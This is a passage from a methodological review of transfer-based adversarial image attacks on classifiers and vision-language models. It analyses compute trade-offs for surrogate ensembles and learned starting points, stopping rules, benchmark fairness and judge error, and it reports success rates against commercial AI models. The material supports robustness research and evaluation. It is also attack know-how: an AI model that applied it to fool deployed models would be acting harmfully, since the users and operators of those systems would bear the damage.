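Success fell to 74.9%, 70.3% and 60.0% with sets of two or one surrogates, and the lowest figure is presumably for a single surrogate. If so, one surrogate with ten crops takes 3,000 passes and succeeds 60.0% of the time, while three surrogates with three crops take 2,700 and succeed 71.7% of the time. The sets of two, at 6,000 passes, did no better than three surrogates with five crops, at 4,500. For a given number of passes, cutting crops seems better than cutting surrogates.

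The answer could be different if compute is measured in FLOPs. ViT-g/14, one of the three surrogates, accounts for about 92% of the image-encoder compute by the estimates above. A two-surrogate attack without it would use less than a tenth of the full attack's compute per step, while one without ViT-B/32 would save less than 2%. Nie and colleagues timed the runs with fewer crops but not those with fewer surrogates, so their timings don't show how much compute the two-surrogate attacks saved.

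The crop results seem to mix two sample sizes. The figures for ten crops match the main experiment, which used 1,000 pairs, but the individual success rates for three, five and eight crops are all whole percentages, which suggests that they come from only 100 pairs. This might explain why going from eight crops to ten added 4.1 points while going from five to eight added only 2.2, even though averaging should produce diminishing returns. Going from three crops to eight, which avoids the mismatch, added 5.6 points.

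Here too, the objective matters more than either cut. FOA-Attack, with the same three surrogates, succeeded 46.2% of the time and took 284 seconds per picture. O-Attack succeeded more often with one surrogate. With three surrogates and three crops, its success rate was higher still, and it took less than a third as long as FOA-Attack.

### Paying for the starting point in advance

An attacker can also do part of the computation before the individual attack. Most of the attacks above start from random noise or an unchanged picture and reuse nothing from earlier attacks. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network, SPARK, to produce a perturbation directly from the two pictures. It refines the perturbation in four rounds and, once trained, needs no gradients from the surrogates. An ordinary attack can then start from that perturbation.

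Producing the starting point costs 0.37 TFLOPs, about as much as two steps of PRAF-Attack with three surrogates. These are the results on the first 1,000 pairs:

| PRAF-Attack with three surrogates | TFLOPs per picture, without training | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone, no attack steps | 0.4 | 53.4 |
| SPARK start, 50 steps | 9.9 | 63.4 |
| Random start, 300 steps | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| SPARK start, 300 steps | 57.4 | 69.0 |
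| Random start, 600 steps | 114.0 | 66.8 |
| SPARK start, 600 steps | 114.4 | 70.2 |

Fifty steps from the learned starting point did slightly better than 300 from a random one, with about a sixth of the compute per image. SPARK alone did much worse on unfamiliar images, with its success rate falling to 40.8% on ImageNet classes missing from its training and 19.9% on ObjectNet. It still helped as a starting point, adding 7.8 and 9.0 points to the 300-step attack on those two sets, compared with 7.4 on the first test set.

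Much of the learned start's benefit fades in longer runs. Over all 3,000 pairs, the learned start added an average of 8.1 points at 300 steps but only 3.1 at 600. All six targets still showed a gain at 600 steps, though two of the gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shahgir and colleagues argue that SPARK does more than speed up the early steps. The results so far support a small lasting advantage, and a run of a few thousand steps would show whether it persists.

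A larger network did not produce a better starting point. Giving each of the four rounds its own weights quadrupled the network's parameters and improved its fit to the surrogates, but its success on the targets fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. Overfitting to the surrogate can evidently happen during the preparation as well as during the attack.

SPARK also allows a closer equal-compute comparison between adding surrogates and adding steps. With five surrogates, 100 steps from the learned start used 298 TFLOPs and reached roughly 72.6% success, about the same as 300 steps from a random start. The same compute would allow about 1,570 steps with three surrogates. Success with three surrogates rose by 1.2 points between 300 and 600 steps, and at that rate it would reach about 72% by step 1,570. The two options are again nearly equal, and this comparison needs a much shorter extrapolation than the earlier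 one.

Both comparisons cover only open models. Shahgir and colleagues tested three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, using five surrogates. The learned start raised average success on these models from 48.8% to 53.2%, but there is no three-surrogate result to compare it with.

### How many inputs before preparation pays off?

The costs per picture in the last table leave out the training, which someone has to pay for once. Suppose preparation costs F, and it reduces the compute needed per input, at the same success rate, from c₀ to c₁. It pays for itself after

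N = F / (c₀ − c₁)

inputs. As a hypothetical example, suppose preparation costs 10 million TFLOPs and cuts each attack from 500 TFLOPs to 100. It breaks even after 10,000,000 / 400 = 25,000 inputs. Someone who attacks only 1,000 inputs would spend 10.1 million TFLOPs with preparation and 0.5 million without it.

SPARK's training took 13.1 million TFLOPs. Shahgir and colleagues' own estimate is 12.9 million, based on 8.192 million training samples at 1.572 TFLOPs each. The figure for each sample covers four rounds of refinement. In every round, the network needed a full training pass, while the surrogates needed only an attack pass, which takes less compute.

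Training a learned start is most worthwhile when the attack it shortens uses a lot of compute. With five surrogates, the learned start cuts the attack from 300 steps to 100 and saves 595 TFLOPs per picture, so the savings match the compute used for training after about 22,000 pictures. With three surrogates, cutting the attack from 300 steps to 50 saves only 47 TFLOPs per picture, so matching it takes about 278,000 pictures.

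These figures hold only if one round of training is enough. Shahgir and colleagues used the same trained network with three surrogates and with five, so both settings share the training compute. But when they scaled or clipped its perturbations from a budget of 16 to 8, success was at most 5.3%, compared with 22.1% for a network trained for the smaller budget. An attacker who needs both budgets therefore has to train twice. However, the researchers have published the trained network, so F is close to zero for anyone who can use it unchanged.

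Preparation can also include modifying the surrogates. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, took four vision transformers and made three randomised versions of each, for example by switching off some attention heads. They tuned the amount of randomness by testing how well attacks made on each version transferred to the other three surrogates. Each attack step then ran every version twice, using 24 passes instead of 4.

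They measured compute in PFLOPs (thousands of TFLOPs). The success rates below are for ten-step momentum attacks, averaged over seven convolutional targets:

| Attack | One-off compute (PFLOPs) | Attack compute (PFLOPs) | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | – | 3.3 | 57.9 |
| SVRE | – | 29.6 | 80.9 |
| SMER | – | 61.3 | 81.0 |
| ViT-EnsembleAttack | 54.1 | 19.7 | 90.2 |

If the attack computation figures cover all 1,000 test images, as their size suggests, the computation saved relative to SMER makes up for the preparation after about 1,300 images. Accounting for the higher success rate would lower that number. Compared with the plain ensemble, the preparation never saves computation at the tested settings, because each attack still takes six times as much, but the attacker gets a higher success rate.

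A longer attack might have produced some of that success too. After ten steps, the plain ensemble attack still failed on more than a fifth of the images for two of its own surrogates, so it had not converged. In a separate test over four base attacks, tripling the step size, which adds no compute, raised average success on convolutional targets from 48.1% to 65.5%. The randomised surrogates alone raised it to 78.8%. To show that randomised surrogates are the better use of compute, Cao and colleagues would need to run the plain ensemble for 60 steps, which would take about as much compute per image as their attack, and retune the larger step size for the longer run.

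## When should an attack run stop, and how should attacks be compared?

An attacker who cannot see the target has no reliable way to tell when to stop. Success on the surrogate comes too early to be useful, and the surrogate's loss can keep improving after transfer has peaked. A separate open model may give a better signal, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Researchers, who can see the target, have to decide when to stop each attack they compare. Which attack transfers best can depend on whether they give each one the same number of steps, the same number of gradient passes or the same amount of time.

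Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) discuss both questions in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose inner workings the attacker can't see. They argue that attackers want the most success they can get in the time they have, so comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps doesn't measure what attackers care about.

### Equal steps or equal time?

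Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks with widely different running times, using four surrogates together and a perturbation budget of 16. They used 100 ImageNet images that all six targets classified correctly. In one comparison, every targeted attack ran for 100 steps instead of the usual 40. In another, every attack ran for 30 minutes per batch of five images on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. They tested the attacked images on the targets after every step to see how success changed during the run.

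Most of the targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 were still improving at 40 steps. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, and the attack still took less time than 40 steps of Admix. The success rate of SMIMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients from neighbouring regions of the image, rose from about 75% to 85%.

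Comparing attacks at equal time instead of equal steps also changed the ranking. At equal steps, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM, a version of SMIMI-FGSM without momentum across steps. But each MIDI-FGSM step took about half as long, and MIDI-FGSM was ahead at equal time.

The large rise is stronger evidence than the reversal. With 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point, so chance could explain a slight lead but not a gain of about 60 points. But the step size may explain part of the rise. Suya and colleagues divide the budget by the usual number of steps, which gives 0.4 per step for targeted attacks. A pixel value would need 40 steps in the same direction to reach its limit. If the longer runs kept this step size, most pixel values had not reached their limit at step 40, and a larger step size might have produced some of the gain sooner.

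The ranking of two query-based attacks also reversed when the measure changed. When the attacks could see only the predicted label, BayesOpt beat RayS if both were limited to few queries, but RayS did much better when Suya and colleagues compared them by local running time. An attacker who fears detection would therefore choose BayesOpt, while one with free access to the target but little computing power would choose RayS.

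Comparing attacks at equal running time is fair only if they run on similar hardware with similarly efficient software. Suya and colleagues used batches of five so that the attack that used the most memory would fit. Attacks that needed less memory could have processed more images at once, so the shared batch size probably understates their speed. Memory limits can also distort running times in the other direction, as in the purifier experiment described earlier. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running time and hardware-independent measures both have merits.

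*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, instead caps the number of forward and backward passes. This count is easier to reproduce on another machine but, like FLOPs, doesn't account for memory use. A report that gives both passes and running time lets readers use whichever suits their question.

### Equal passes and equally strong baselines

Counting backward passes can also change the explanation for an attack's success. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) examined three attacks that compute many gradients per step, including variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM. For each attack, they built a baseline that altered the image in the same way, made the same number of backward passes and just averaged the gradients. All three baselines beat the corresponding attacks. The extra gradients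 seem to explain most of the attacks' success, rather than the mechanisms their inventors proposed.

A weak baseline can make a new method look useful even when the number of steps is the same. Li and colleagues ran 100-step attacks from ten surrogates at a budget of 8 and measured the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Base attack | Alone (%) | With NAA added (%) |
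|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 91.6 | 72.7 |
| Momentum and four random alterations | 42.4 | 42.6 |

NAA, which attacks the surrogate's most important internal features, lowered accuracy by 19 points when added to the basic attack. It made no useful difference when added to the stronger attack, which alters a single copy of the image at each step. A researcher who tested NAA only on the basic attack would have greatly overestimated its value to an attacker.

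The baseline also needs the same resources as the attack. Suya and colleagues compared ODS-RGF, an attack that uses both surrogates and queries, with the Square Attack, which uses only queries. ODS-RGF needed an average of 1,242 queries and Square 2,317. They then gave Square the same four surrogates, tried ordinary transfer first and sent queries only for the images where transfer failed, which reduced Square's average to 117 queries.

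### Stopping signals from the surrogate

An attack run that ends as soon as the input fools the surrogate can stop far too early. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising.

Stopping when the surrogate's loss levels off looks more promising. In the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, success on the target stopped rising after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, and the loss changed only slightly after that. But against an adversarially trained Inception v3, untargeted success peaked at about ten steps, while the surrogate loss kept improving for the attacker until the end of the run. The later progress was specific to the surrogates, for the reasons given earlier. At the usual untargeted step size of 1.6, a pixel's change also needs ten steps to reach the limit of 16, so later steps could do little except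 rearrange the perturbation.

Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off. A researcher can do that, but a real attacker can't see how the success rate on the target changes as the attack runs. Suya and colleagues leave finding a better signal for when to stop to future work.

The simplest alternative is to run a generous fixed number of steps. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that most kinds of transfer attack were close to their best at 50 steps and then levelled off, so for targets like these, running more steps mainly wastes computation.

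The best stopping point can differ between undefended and defended models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested a momentum attack with random resizing and shifting. The paper reports that increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 raised success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%, while success on defended models rose and then fell. Large step sizes worked better on undefended models, and small ones worked better on defended models.

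*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) reports that in runs of more than 500 steps, an example that had begun to transfer usually kept transferring. But the researchers had first removed every example that did not transfer at the end, including any that had worked earlier and then stopped working. The result therefore doesn't show how often a transferring example stops transferring by the end of a run, which is the failure that matters most when choosing a stopping rule.

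### A held-out model as a stopping signal

Machine-learning developers often stop training when error on held-out data starts to rise. An attacker could similarly keep one open model out of the surrogate set, test the current input on it every few steps, and submit the version that worked best on that model. The attack never uses this model's gradients, so progress on it is less likely to reflect quirks of the surrogates.

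The two-coordinate example from earlier shows when this would help. The surrogate's loss was lowest at b = 4 and the target's at b = 0. If a held-out model's loss has the same form but is lowest at b = 1, it reaches its minimum at step 6, when the target's loss is 0.056. That is worse than the target's best value of 0.024, at step 3, but far better than its value of 0.791 at step 100. If the held-out model's loss were lowest at b = 4, it would fall along with the surrogate's and would not show that the target's loss was rising. The held-out model therefore has to differ from the surrogates in some of the ways the target does.

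Each check needs only a forward computation, which is about half the work of an attack pass. Checking a model of the same size at every step adds about 50% to the computation with one surrogate and one view, but less than 2% with three surrogates and ten views.

The larger drawback may be losing a surrogate. Under the logarithmic law for ensembles described earlier, if each doubling adds 8 points, holding back one of two surrogates loses 8 points, while holding back one of 64 loses about 0.2. An attacker with few models could use the held-out model to choose a number of steps on practice images, then return it to the ensemble for the real attack. The larger ensemble might need a different number of steps, though.

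Averaging over practice images also avoids relying on a single image's result. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that it is hard to predict whether a given perturbation will transfer to a given target. One held-out model may be a poor guide to when to stop on one image but still show roughly when success peaks across several hundred images.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that the momentum attack transferred best partway through its run. To compare attacks fairly, it evaluated each image at the step that had worked best on all the other images. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) used the same procedure. This procedure holds out the image being evaluated, but it still chooses the step using results from the target model. It therefore estimates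 what an attacker could achieve by knowing the best step for that target, which a transfer attacker does not know.

BETAK, whose running times appeared earlier, comes closer. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacks a ResNet-50 surrogate and tests the perturbation from each step on two other models that stand in for the target. BETAK then selects the step at which the perturbation fools those models least and adjusts the starting point to make the perturbation at that step stronger. Selecting a step this way made little difference when the inner runs had ten steps. Without the selection, runs of 20 steps had lower success on some targets than runs of ten, but with it they gave the best results.

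BETAK's results suggest that other models can be used to detect when extra steps do harm. But BETAK does not test a stopping rule, because it looks for the worst step rather than the best and also uses the stand-in models' gradients. A direct test would choose the stopping step using one group of open models, measure success on another group, and compare the result with fixed run lengths and with the best step in hindsight.

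BETAK's results show why the models that guide an attack cannot also serve as test targets. On the two stand-in models used for guidance, its success rate was an average of 16.5 points higher than that of BPA, the strongest rival in the same test. On the seven other models, the gain was only 6.6 points. Li and colleagues guard against this kind of bias by tuning their attacks' settings on 500 images that do not appear in the test, then testing on 15 additional targets that played no part in the tuning. The same precaution would work for choosing the number of steps.

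### What has changed since 2023?

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues makes results easier to compare by testing many attacks on the same 1,000 images, classifiers and defences, at the fixed run lengths given earlier (10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones). However, it does not solve the problem of unequal computation. Wang and colleagues call for researchers to report computational overhead, but their own tables list success rates without passes or running times.

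This matters for the conclusion that several newer attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM. One of these, AI-FGTM, has an average success rate of 31.0% over the 12 models other than the surrogate, compared with 48.8% for VMI-FGSM. But AI-FGTM computes one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM by default also computes gradients at 20 extra sampled points. The result shows that VMI-FGSM is stronger at ten steps, but it doesn't show that VMI-FGSM would be stronger with the same number of gradient passes.

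The benchmark's published averages include the surrogate, which the basic attack fools almost every time. On those averages, the single-step attack leads the ten-step basic attack by 2.6 points, 30.3% to 27.7%. Leaving out the surrogate widens the lead to 7.0 points. Averages that include the surrogate can therefore hide much of the harm that extra steps do to transfer.

The success rate also counts wrong answers that the target would have given on the unaltered image. Most gradient-based attacks score between 40% and 45% against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, even those much weaker elsewhere. The model's ordinary errors probably account for much of that figure. Suya and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that every target classified correctly.

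### What can go wrong in a robustness claim?

A developer who tests a defence at ten steps may stop before the attack becomes effective. Suya and colleagues' results on DenseNet-201 show that the resulting error can be large. Jia and colleagues found a smaller error on commercial models, where success was still rising after 100 steps. The developer needs results at several run lengths, because a long run alone can also mislead if success on a hardened target peaks early.

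Choosing the best of these results afterwards creates the opposite error. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 80% at five different run lengths, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 images. The highest of the five results will average about 85% by chance. Reusing the same images reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The best result on the curve is a useful cautious estimate of what a lucky attacker could do, but it overestimates the success an attacker should expect.

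Counting an input as successful if it worked at any step exaggerates the success rate further, as in the risk-compute curves described earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates the effect of repeated attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. Versions of an input from neighbouring steps are far from independent, so the inflation within one run would be smaller.

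Small samples make close comparisons unreliable. When success is near 50% and each attack has its own set of images, chance can produce a gap in success rates of 14 percentage points with 100 images per attack, 4 with 1,000, or 2 with 5,000. Testing both attacks on the same images narrows these margins.

More images do not correct the errors of a judge model that decides whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, the judge reports

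reported rate = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attack A succeeds 50% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on its outputs. Attack B succeeds 45% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 15% on its outputs. The judge reports success rates of 42.5% for A and 51% for B, which reverses their order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns of this possibility.

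The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems receive success rates of 46% and 60% only because the judge scores their answers with different accuracy. Judge errors could also distort a curve of success against steps if longer runs change the style or length of the answers. Checking a sample of answers by hand at each run length would help detect this.

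Easy test settings can hide differences between attacks. Wang and colleagues, in their work on purifiers, argue that untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 can overstate transfer, and they use targeted attacks and a budget of 4 as checks. Suya and colleagues likewise found that most attacks approached 100% success on ordinary models at the larger budget, while the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points against an adversarially trained target. The best attack also changed between hard settings. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most, but VMI-FGSM beat it on a defended Inception-ResNet.

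### What a fair report contains

- The surrogates, steps, step size and views per step, with total passes or FLOPs, running time and hardware. Preparation and tuning have their own costs, which belong beside the cost per input.
- Success on each target at several run lengths, separate from success on the surrogate, and continued until the curve levels off or falls.
- The rule for choosing the final step, fixed before the researcher sees the test results, and the separate models and images used to set it.
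- A strong baseline with the same surrogates and the same number of passes, tuned with equal care.
- At least one harder test, such as a targeted attack, a smaller budget or an adversarially trained target.
- The number of inputs, the margin of error, the target's error rate on unaltered inputs and the judge's error rate on a sample checked by hand.
- For images, results after saving them in an ordinary file format, as the 2026 benchmark recommends, and applying the target's usual resizing and cropping. Li and colleagues found that skipping this preparation made targets look slightly more vulnerable.
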